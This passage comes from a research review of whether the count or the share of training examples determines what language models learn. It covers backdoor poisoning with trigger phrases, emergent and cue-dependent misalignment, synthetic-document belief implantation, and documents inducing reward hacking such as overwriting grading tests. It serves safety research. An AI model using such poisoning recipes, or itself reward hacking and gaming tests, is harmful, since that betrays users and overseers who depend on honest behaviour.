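The best evidence that the number of fragments matters, not their share, comes from data poisoning. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained three models for each combination,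 72 in all.

Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on all four model sizes and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in each model, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

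The models grew along with their corpora, and Chang and colleagues found that a larger model gains more from each exposure to a fact, so the larger models' greater ability could have hidden some loss from dilution. The runs with half and double the data avoid this problem by keeping model size fixed, but they vary the share by only a factor of four.

The fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are cleaner because they reduce the share of poisoned examples while keeping their number and the model fixed. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack's success, and the result was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

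One detail of the design matters for inference, though. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They diluted the poison with harmless instructions, so there was still one refusal for each poisoned example, and the refusals were the examples most like the poisoned ones.

The pretraining result counts against the idea that a model loses what it learned from each document before the next relevant one comes up. In the largest run, poisoned documents appeared about once every billion tokens, five times the distance between City 50337 fragments in a trillion-token corpus.

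Spreading poisoned examples across more batches may even help. In another experiment, the researchers resumed the pretraining of a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar success for the same number of poisoned examples, but the model needed more examples when many of them shared a batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data as well as a certain amount of that data. If the 5,045 fragments about City 50337 were scattered through pretraining, they would contribute to roughly 5,000 steps, compared with fewer than 800 in the original fine-tuning.

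### What clean text contradicts

A trigger with a fixed response is much easier to learn than an unstated fact. Every poisoned document shows both the trigger and the response, so 250 documents give the model 250 complete examples. A single distance from City 50337 reveals very little about which city it is, so the model has to combine several fragments before it can learn the city's identity.

The poisoned documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens. 250 of them therefore contained 420,000 tokens, more than the 252,250 estimated earlier for all 5,045 fragments about the city. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

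The other advantage of a trigger is that clean text never contradicts it, because clean text never contains it. A little algebra shows how this could decide whether count or share matters. Suppose that, in some kind of context, a share *s* of the training examples show behaviour A and the rest show behaviour B, with nothing in the context to tell them apart. A model that gives A the probability *p* has an average loss of

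L(*p*) = −*s* × log *p* − (1 − *s*) × log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*s* ÷ *p* + (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = *s*. The model therefore does best by showing the behaviour exactly as often as it appears in the data, so the share of examples determines the best rate. Adding more examples in the same proportions doesn't change that rate, but it helps the model reach it more reliably.

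A trigger changes the calculation because only documents that contain it affect what the model should write after it. Among those documents, *s* is 1 whether the rest of the corpus holds a billion tokens or a trillion. Share still matters in a sense, but only the share among documents with the trigger, which unrelated text can't lower.

City 50337 has only the second advantage. Every document that uses the code name is a genuine clue, so the rest of the corpus doesn't contradict it, but each clue is weak. A general disposition has neither advantage, since a trillion tokens of ordinary text contain countless examples of people behaving differently. Real models don't separate contexts perfectly or train to the optimum, so the algebra is only a guide.

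### 2,000 examples as good as 4,000

The main evidence that the share matters comes from Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on answers from a model instructed to love Catholicism, after removing every answer that gave this away. They measured how often Gemma named Catholicism when asked for its favourite. Mixing 2,000 of these poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, which is the same 40% share. They conclude that the percentage determines success, and note that this contrasts with Souly and colleagues' finding.

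However, both of those sets are 40% poisoned, so the comparison shows only that doubling the count added nothing at a fixed share. It doesn't show what happens when the share falls and the count stays the same. Count could still be what matters if 2,000 examples had already produced the full effect. To separate the explanations, we would need to compare 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 with the same 2,000 among 10,000 or 100,000. The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues make this kind of comparison, so the evidence for count is better designed to separate the two, although it comes from an easier task.

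The results may not conflict. The poisoned examples about Catholicism had no trigger and looked much like the clean ones, so *s* is 0.4 in both sets and the algebra predicts the same outcome. If this explanation is right, what a model learns about a context depends on the number of poisoned examples when the context appears only in them, and on their share when it also appears in clean text.

### Mixing bad advice with good

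Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a test of broad inference under dilution. The model is trained on bad code or bad advice, with no statement that the assistant is malicious, so it has to generalise to a character who would give such answers. Researchers have mixed the bad examples with good ones in many proportions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of request. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only at 75% incorrect answers and was still mild.

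The OpenAI researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

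This feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, for both code and health advice, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples was 5 to 15 times as large. The intermediate view predicts this kind of gap between what a model has learned and how it behaves.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the total at 6,000 examples, so we can't use these mixtures to separate count from share. The 5% mixture contained 300 bad examples, and the 25% mixture contained 1,500. Perhaps 300 bad examples are too few to change behaviour, however small the rest of the training set is. The researchers also say their figures aren't a lower bound, since earlier poisoning attacks worked with much smaller fractions.

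Good data can quickly undo this kind of misalignment. The OpenAI researchers misaligned a model with 6,000 insecure answers, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5% in the same number of steps. In a shuffled pretraining corpus, clean text follows every bad example, so on this evidence a general disposition would have little chance to build up.

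### Misalignment behind a cue

That conclusion depends on the questions used to test the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat in various proportions. They asked the models eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", first on their own and then with an instruction to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure training examples.

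| | Standard questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | With the coding instruction, 20% insecure code | With the coding instruction, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When even a tenth of the data was ordinary chat, nearly all the misalignment on the standard questions disappeared. On questions with the coding cue, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment. This is roughly what the algebra predicts, because the clean examples were chat, so the bad examples made up none of the chat data and nearly all of the coding data in every mixture. The researchers report that models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers to questions with the cue. They found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

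Behind the averages, misalignment didn't always rise with the share of insecure code. On certain questions, it peaked at an intermediate mixture and then declined as the share rose further. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at three of the mixtures, and the differences were too large to be noise.

The cue can also be a topic. In a second experiment, the models trained on recipes that were poisonous whenever they contained fish and harmless otherwise. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less clearly, giving some misaligned answers to the standard questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

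*ContextLift* (2026) reports similar results for other kinds of bad advice. Without safety data, 34–38% of answers to questions with no cue were misaligned. With 20% generic safety data, 1.9–5.6% were. Adding a single sentence that hinted at the subject of the bad advice raised the figure to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. These results are hard to explain by the number of bad examples or their overall share. Each fell by at most about a fifth, whether the safety data replaced bad examples or was added to them, yet misalignment without a cue fell by a factor of at least six.

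### A cue works without any clean data

Diluting bad examples with clean ones might itself teach a model to limit its misbehaviour to one context, because the clean examples show it where to behave. Saxena (2026) tested this in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* by leaving out the clean data. He fine-tuned three open models (Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) on 1,247 examples of bad medical advice, each with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags.

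Without that instruction, at most 1% of the models' answers were misaligned. With it, the rates were 22.8% for Qwen, 13.0% for Llama and 12.2% for Gemma. The models had associated the misbehaviour with the tags, although they never saw a good answer without them. Rewording the instruction only roughly halved Qwen's rate, so the model was responding to more than the exact wording. The separation was weaker for bad financial advice, where 6–16% of answers were misaligned even without the tags.

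Saxena also kept the bad examples constant and added clean ones, which changes the share of bad examples but not their number. With all 423 available clean examples, the rates with the tags were 11.8–21.8%, almost the same as before. He concludes that mixing plays no role in creating the separation. But the experiment tests only a narrow range of dilution, because 423 clean examples lower the share of bad ones only from 100% to 75%.

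He also describes a more diluted variant, from earlier work, of the experiment with harmless facts that match Hitler's biography. The researchers put the facts between tags and mixed them with normal data, so that they made up only 3% of the training data. The model became broadly misaligned, but only when the tags were present. This is probably the most relevant result, because the model still worked out who the facts described despite the dilution. The tags presumably helped by marking which answers belonged together, as a code name would.

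### Which clean data, and which questions

If the algebra is roughly right, the subject of the clean data should matter more than its amount. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues found something like this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They spread benign examples evenly through four sets of bad answers (on code, law, medicine and security) and varied the added amount from 1% to 50%. Randomly chosen examples had a mediocre effect on misalignment and made the models' answers less coherent.

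Selecting the training examples worked best of all the methods they tried. They measured how well an aligned model and several deliberately misaligned models predicted the answer in each candidate example, and kept the examples where the misaligned models did much worse. They also dropped refusals, which had made the models less coherent. A malicious character would be least likely to write the examples they kept, so training on them directly opposed the malicious disposition.

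Very little of a pretraining corpus has been chosen this way. A recipe or a court judgment only weakly contradicts a malicious disposition, so a trillion tokens of ordinary text may dilute that disposition less than the amount suggests. Quantity might make up for this, but nobody has measured how much ordinary text it takes to match the effect of a given amount of chosen text.

Researchers also disagree about whether interleaving benign data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* studied Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and traced much of the disagreement to how misalignment is tested. The standard questions are short, and longer ones gave substantially different rates of misalignment. Some of the near-zero rates reported for diluted training may therefore reflect question length, independently of any cue.

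All these experiments diluted fine-tuning data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also varied the pretraining data, but they used a very small model and invented token sequences. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first step of a sequence or the last. They labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", trained the model to prefer the aligned one everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on the misaligned one in a single combination of topic and task.

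For a hard task, the misaligned preference spread further when the pretraining data had contained a larger fraction of misaligned answers. So the share of misaligned answers in pretraining can affect what later training brings out, as the intermediate view suggests. But those answers appeared outright, so the model didn't have to infer them.

### Four to six orders of magnitude

The table compares the lowest shares mentioned above with the share the City 50337 fragments would have in a trillion tokens (0.000025%).

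| Experiment | What the model learned | Share | Multiple of the City 50337 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% of tokens | 6 |
| Hitler facts between tags | a persona, shown only with the tags | 3% of examples | 120,000 |
| Dubiński and colleagues | broad misalignment, shown with a coding cue | 5% of examples | 200,000 |
| Wang and colleagues at OpenAI | a more active "toxic persona" feature | 5% of examples | 200,000 |
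| Wang and colleagues at OpenAI | broad misalignment without a cue | 25% of examples | 1,000,000 |
| Draganov and colleagues | a preference for Catholicism | 40% of examples | 1,600,000 |

Simple triggers work at almost the share we're interested in. But when the model has to infer a character or a preference, the smallest share tested is about five orders of magnitude larger than the share the evidence would have in a trillion-token corpus. For Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, the gap would be nearly six orders of magnitude.

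The comparison is a little unfair, because the fragments about the city are very short. If the 6,000 insecure coding answers from the original emergent misalignment experiment were scattered through a trillion tokens, and each were 300 tokens long (an assumption), they would make up 0.00018% of the corpus. The 5% mixture would still be about 28,000 times more concentrated. By this estimate, more than four orders of magnitude of dilution remain untested.

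The experiments that kept the count fixed cover even less of this range. For broad misalignment, Saxena lowered the share from 100% to 75%, and Kaczér and colleagues probably went no lower than half. No experiment on inference has matched the hundredfold dilution in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

The cues might also stop working somewhere in the untested range. In the mixtures of insecure code and chat, nearly everything that looked like a coding task was insecure, but a pretraining corpus contains an enormous amount of ordinary code. If a tenth of a trillion-token corpus is code, the 6,000 insecure answers would make up only 0.0018% of that code. Evidence would stay undiluted as the corpus grows only if its cue hardly ever appears in other text, as with a nonsense trigger or the name "City 50337". An attacker can add such a cue on purpose, but the natural evidence for a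 hazardous fact would usually lack one.

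## What training on synthetic documents shows and does not show

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is more like pretraining than most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far, because the model learns from news articles, textbook passages and research papers instead of thousands of examples in one narrow format. Researchers have measured how many documents it takes to teach a model a claim, and some have moved the documents into pretraining itself. Nearly all of these documents are explicit evidence, since they state the claim or take it for granted. The measurements are therefore of limited use for estimating what a model could infer from implicit fragments spread across a trillion tokens.

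### From an imagined world to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one claim per model. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's decision to turn down a rival league. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One claim was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is really 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

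1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that might exist in that world, think of specific documents of each type, and write them in full.
3. Have a model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put a short tag in front of every document, which the model doesn't have to predict, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
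5. Fine-tune a finished chat model on the mixture, scoring it on its predictions of the text as in pretraining.

The main runs used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages.

The models applied the claims to new questions as well as repeating them. After learning the false baking temperature, a model used it to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out differently. The models also kept most of the implanted beliefs after a debate in which another model argued against them. The absurd beliefs were less robust. The model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but could also identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

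No document gave the maintenance budget, so the model's inference about it is a kind of out-of-context reasoning (OOCR). But the model reasoned from a stated claim to its consequences, whereas inductive OOCR means inferring an unstated claim from its consequences. A test of inductive OOCR with cakes would need documents that mention things like short baking times and worn-out ovens but never give the temperature.

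### What the dose curve measures

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief in the documents' claims typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 million to 5 million tokens). At 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible claims was strong, while belief in the absurd ones kept strengthening up to 40,000.

We can convert these doses into shares of a trillion-token corpus, using the same batches of 4 million tokens as before:

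| Documents | Tokens | Share of a trillion tokens | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 million | 0.0001% | 125 steps |
| 10,000 | 5 million | 0.0005% | 25 steps |

These shares are only 4 to 20 times that of the City 50337 fragments, but no model in the experiment learned anything at such a share, so SDF is not good evidence that inference survives dilution. Under the standard recipe, documents about the claim make up half of the training set however many there are. The dose curve therefore raises the count at a fixed share, whereas dilution lowers the share at a fixed count. Dividing the token count by a trillion doesn't show what would happen if someone added the other trillion tokens.

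Training conditions would also be very different in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues typically used batches of eight documents, so each document made up about an eighth of its batch. The same document would make up 1/8,000 of a pretraining batch of 4 million tokens. Their models trained on several documents about the claim at nearly every step and were tested as soon as training ended, so they had little opportunity to forget it. The models had also finished pretraining before they trained on the first document.

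Even the document count is difficult to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed and used fewer distinct documents, so the models trained on each one more often. This worked about as well for the more plausible claims, but belief in one of the absurd claims fell from 80% to 50% when the models had 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000. Part of the apparent threshold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents must therefore be a need for more exposures, which repeating documents can supply.

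Training repeatedly on the same documents can work here because every document contains the claim. It would help less with inferring an unstated fact that requires many independent pieces of evidence, such as the bias of a coin.

### When other documents disagree

A model trained on a false claim about cakes also sees recipes that give the right temperature. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this kind of conflict by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They wrote up well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, in many styles, with either the right answer or a plausible wrong one ("ball"). They varied the proportion of wrong versions.

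When 10% of the versions were wrong, the models gave the wrong answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the versions were wrong, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Many of the remaining answers matched neither version. This is broadly what the earlier algebra predicts for documents that contradict each other in the same context.

Every document in the corpus was about one of the 52 facts in the experiment, so in the 10% condition the other 90% of documents contradicted the false versions. This condition therefore doesn't test dilution with unrelated text, which would leave the ratio between true and false versions unchanged. The experiment also kept the corpus the same size, so the number of false versions rose with their proportion.

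False documents added to pretraining data would compete with documents that state the truth. Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 pages (an invented figure) that give 350°F as the temperature for cakes. Adding 10,000 false documents would make the false version about 9% of the total, close to the ratio at which Churina and colleagues' models rarely gave the wrong answer. The number of documents that worked in SDF might therefore have very little effect in pretraining.

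A model has no existing beliefs about City 50337 to compete with the new evidence. Slocum and colleagues found that the prior probability a model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how successfully they could implant it. In this respect, the amount of text used in SDF may overstate how much a model needs in order to learn about something new.

Churina and colleagues also report that the models' preferences often changed abruptly after long periods with little change. If inference from fragments behaves the same way, a test with slightly too little evidence could show no inference at all. But it may not, because their models only had to switch between two stated answers.

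### Vague documents and varied documents

To find out what makes SDF work, Slocum and colleagues started with deliberately poor documents. These contradicted the description of the imagined world in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of being artificial, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". The researchers then asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to revise the documents, focusing on different faults.

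Making the documents more consistent with the imagined world or more direct in their support for the claim strengthened belief substantially. Making them more realistic helped much less. It made little difference whether the people and institutions in them were real and respected, invented, or missing.

Evidence can be implicit without being vague. The distance from City 50337 to Santiago is precise and agrees with all the other distances to within the noise, though it doesn't name the hidden city. GPT-3.5 identified hidden cities about half the time from 5,045 such fragments, or roughly 250,000 tokens, which is less text than Slocum and colleagues' models needed to adopt a claim that their documents stated. So even if vague support for a claim weakens belief, it is reasonable but not certain to infer that documents that never state the claim are weaker still, and that a model might need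 far more than 10,000 of them even without dilution.

The comparison is loose, because the models and tests were different and the SDF models had to abandon an existing belief. It does suggest that implicit evidence can be quite efficient when it is precise and consistent. Natural clues are seldom either. A hint about a hazardous laboratory step in an ordinary protocol may be vague as well as implicit, and other documents may contain mistakes that support a different conclusion. The SDF result is evidence against models being able to infer facts reliably from clues like these.

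The results on document variety are more encouraging. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document was a paraphrase of the world description. More variety hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved their use of the claim in indirect reasoning and other tasks.

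This also supports the argument that variety in pretraining data helps. However, all 40,000 documents were based on one description of the world, so they were consistent as well as varied. In a natural corpus, more variety usually means less consistency. Every document also supported the claim, so the experiment shows that variety helps a model connect a stated claim to other knowledge, but not whether it helps a model infer an unstated one.

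### Recalling a claim without acting on it

Slocum and colleagues add web pages and the tag because, without them, the model mentions the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. But models trained with SDF sometimes recall the claim when asked about it and don't use it in tasks where it should matter. Some researchers who wanted their models to act on implanted facts have therefore left out the web pages and the tag. They also got better results by writing documents that closely resembled the eventual task.

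These are working practices, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of each change carefully. But if mixing in an equal amount of other text can noticeably reduce how readily a model uses a fact, pretraining might reduce it much further, because it has perhaps a million tokens of other text for each relevant one. A model could then know the fact but still fail most tests of whether it had inferred it.

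Implanting a claim also doesn't reliably change a model's related beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used SDF to implant three absurd claims in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. A linear probe then estimated the probability each model assigned to the claim and to 20 statements that the claim made more likely. For example, the discovery of a new dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula.

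| False claim | Model size | Change in the claim itself | Change in related statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Calculations depend on location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model's belief in related statements always rose, but its belief in some unrelated statements changed too. The larger model was more selective, and in two of three cases its belief in the claim rose while its belief in related statements fell slightly. The sets of statements are small and the probe measures belief indirectly, so these modest differences may not mean much.

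*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) tested topics closer to values, using SDF documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. Training on these documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions, but not to loosely related ones, and it didn't change the models' behaviour on downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs did affect a downstream task about gender bias.

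This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that models use implanted facts in practical work. The difference may be due to the tasks. Software for a smart oven needs a baking temperature, and the implanted false claim supplies one. Information about factory farming doesn't determine an action in the same way, because its effect also depends on the model's values.

Training on many synthetic documents doesn't reliably make a model act on the beliefs they teach, either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, mixed with an equal amount of web text. The documents described reward hacking (scoring well on a task by defeating its purpose) as compatible with being a well-behaved model. They were meant to keep a model that later learned to reward hack from concluding that it was bad in general. According to the paper's subtitle,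 they didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

### Describing a disposition outright

Documents about how a model behaves sometimes change its behaviour, though. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated two sets of documents about Claude. One set (149.9 million tokens) described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other (92.3 million tokens) described it as never reward hacking. Both sets discussed the behaviour in general terms, without demonstrations. The researchers then trained pretrained models on each set for three passes.

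In the largest model of one series, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The effects varied across the smaller models. After training that resembled Anthropic's usual post-training, the most harmful effects, such as overwriting the tests that grade the model's code, almost disappeared, but some milder effects remained.

Hu and colleagues call the volume of text a key limitation. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, but even that is more than ten times what Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a plausible false claim. The documents also stated the disposition, so the model only had to apply a description of "Claude" to itself. In *Weird Generalization*, the model had to infer which character its harmless-looking examples described.

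One of their follow-up experiments fits the intermediate view fairly well. They took models that showed very little reward-seeking after supervised training and trained them further in an environment that encouraged reward hacking. Reward-seeking increased in all the models, but those previously trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude showed substantially more of it. The documents had left an effect that ordinary tests didn't reveal. The experiment is limited evidence about dilution because the documents described the behavior explicitly and had a training stage to themselves.

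### Putting the documents into pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. They wrote 2,671 scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as making its successor loyal to its own values. For each scenario, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the acceptable action and about 2,800 in which it takes the misaligned one.

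Some models received one of these sets throughout training, as about 1% of their tokens. Others received it only in midtraining, again at about 1%, and others only in an extra final stage of 1 billion tokens, where it made up half the text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The "new scenarios" came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

| AI-related training text | Original scenarios, before post-training | New scenarios, before post-training | Original scenarios, after post-training |
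|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text only | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Misaligned AIs, final stage only | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Aligned AIs, final stage only | 1% | 1% | 15% |

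All the models went through the same post-training. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained throughout on text about aligned AIs.

Synthetic documents can evidently influence a model's choices when they make up 1% of a full pretraining run. The effect extends to scenarios that none of the documents covered, so the model learned something more general than 2,671 separate answers. Natural text also seems to have an effect, because removing most discussion of AI made the models choose the misaligned action less often. But that text was not scarce, since the filter used to remove it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

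The midtraining and final-stage models in the table received the same 500 million tokens of synthetic text, but that text made up about 1% of the midtraining data and 50% of the final-stage data. Diluting the text fifty-fold reduced its effect only modestly. For example, documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by 22 percentage points in midtraining and by 29 in the final stage. Some of the difference may arise because the final-stage models saw the documents later in training.

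This is one of the better results supporting the view that count matters more than share, but it doesn't test forgetting. With batches of about 4.2 million tokens, a 1% share puts more than 50 of these documents in every batch, so the models never went a batch without seeing them. A 1% share is also 40,000 times the share of the City 50337 fragments in a trillion tokens. Each scenario's own documents made up about 0.0004% of the training data, but the results on new scenarios suggest that the models learned from the whole set.

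The other comparison is harder to reconcile with the count view. The models that saw the documents throughout training had the same midtraining documents as the midtraining-only models, plus ten times as many in pretraining. If evidence simply added up, they should have changed at least as much, but before post-training they changed less. Tice and colleagues say they lack a clear explanation for dynamics like this.

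The earlier documents seem to have had a different effect after post-training. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs throughout chose the misaligned action 13% of the time, compared with 24% for the midtraining-only model. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout also behaved better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

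Both results fit the idea that pretraining can have effects that appear only after later training, although the second effect went in the opposite direction to the documents. The exact ordering may not mean much because the researchers could train each recipe only once, but they cite other work that found training fairly stable across repeated runs.

### Further from the training documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tried the method on a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. Between pretraining and reasoning training, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on documents about misaligned AIs, and a third skipped this stage. None of the three had safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

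On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On a range of chat tests, including one for deception in realistic conversations, the two models trained on documents about AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

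Dilution can't explain this failure, because the midtraining stage contained only the documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AIs in the documents behave. It also says that 340 million tokens may be too few. So if a model trained on diluted evidence showed no change in realistic behaviour, concentrated evidence might not have changed it either.

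The documents in both studies were also close to explicit evidence. Each described an AI's choice and explained why the AI rejected the alternative, so a single document could reveal most of the disposition, which a fragment by definition can't do.

Tice and colleagues also tried a less direct approach. They added kind, dependable AI characters to public-domain fiction, such as a cheerful AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. The resulting 5,219 stories contained about 881 million tokens, more than the 500 million tokens of direct documents in midtraining. The stories were much less effective than the direct documents at making models choose the aligned action.

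The researchers offer several possible reasons. Stories spend most of their tokens on plot and scenery, which leaves fewer about the AI. The direct documents also resembled the test questions. Finally, a model of this size may be unable to generalize from everyday kindness to decisions about deception or power. Any of these would be a greater obstacle for natural fragments, which are usually less similar to the eventual question and may not show the disposition at all.

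## Experiments that could settle the question

Nobody seems to have scattered clues to an unstated fact through a pretraining corpus at a realistic proportion and then asked the model for the fact. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer and reading list, lists four papers on inductive out-of-context reasoning, all of which rely on fine-tuning. The closest thing to a direct test, which appeared in October 2026, mixes implicit evidence into real pretraining text, but at a very high proportion.

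### A hidden family tree in the pretraining data

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight things with nonsense names and arranged them in a family tree. Each had nonsense properties, and close relatives shared more of them than distant ones did. The training sentences, built from 30 templates, paired things with properties and never mentioned the tree.

To find out whether a model had learned the tree, the researchers taught it a new property of one thing and tested a close relative. For example, the training text said that a "bisder" "chubbles bragely", but never said this of its nearest relative, the "ruper". They compared the log-probability of that property for the ruper with the log-probability of properties taught only for more distant relatives:

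induction advantage = log P(close relative's property | ruper) − average log P(distant relatives' properties | ruper)

The researchers resumed pretraining partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, on the original data. For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in each batch were synthetic. The models came to favour the close relative's property. When they left out the shared properties, so that nothing indicated which things were related, this preference disappeared. A clustering method applied to OLMo 2 1B's internal activity also recovered the whole tree.

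This is inference from implicit evidence, learned by next-token prediction with the evidence mixed into ordinary web text. Earlier results were less encouraging. The 2023 survey *Language Model Behavior* describes work in which seeing "A robin is a bird" in pretraining did not make a model more likely to predict "Robins can fly".

But the evidence made up 2–4% of the tokens, around 100,000 times the share of the City 50337 fragments in a trillion tokens, and appeared in every batch, so it was hardly diluted. Each synthetic sequence also covered all the things and properties at one level of the tree. The sequences weren't fragments, strictly speaking, because the models could compare relatives within a single sequence, which was enough to show which things belong together at that level. The researchers also measured probabilities and didn't ask the models to describe the tree.

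Some other results do bear on dilution. The models lost the advantage after training on the synthetic text stopped, so models forget inferred structure as well as stated facts. Models with more prior pretraining generally showed a larger advantage, whereas Chang and colleagues found that further pretraining didn't help a model absorb stated facts.

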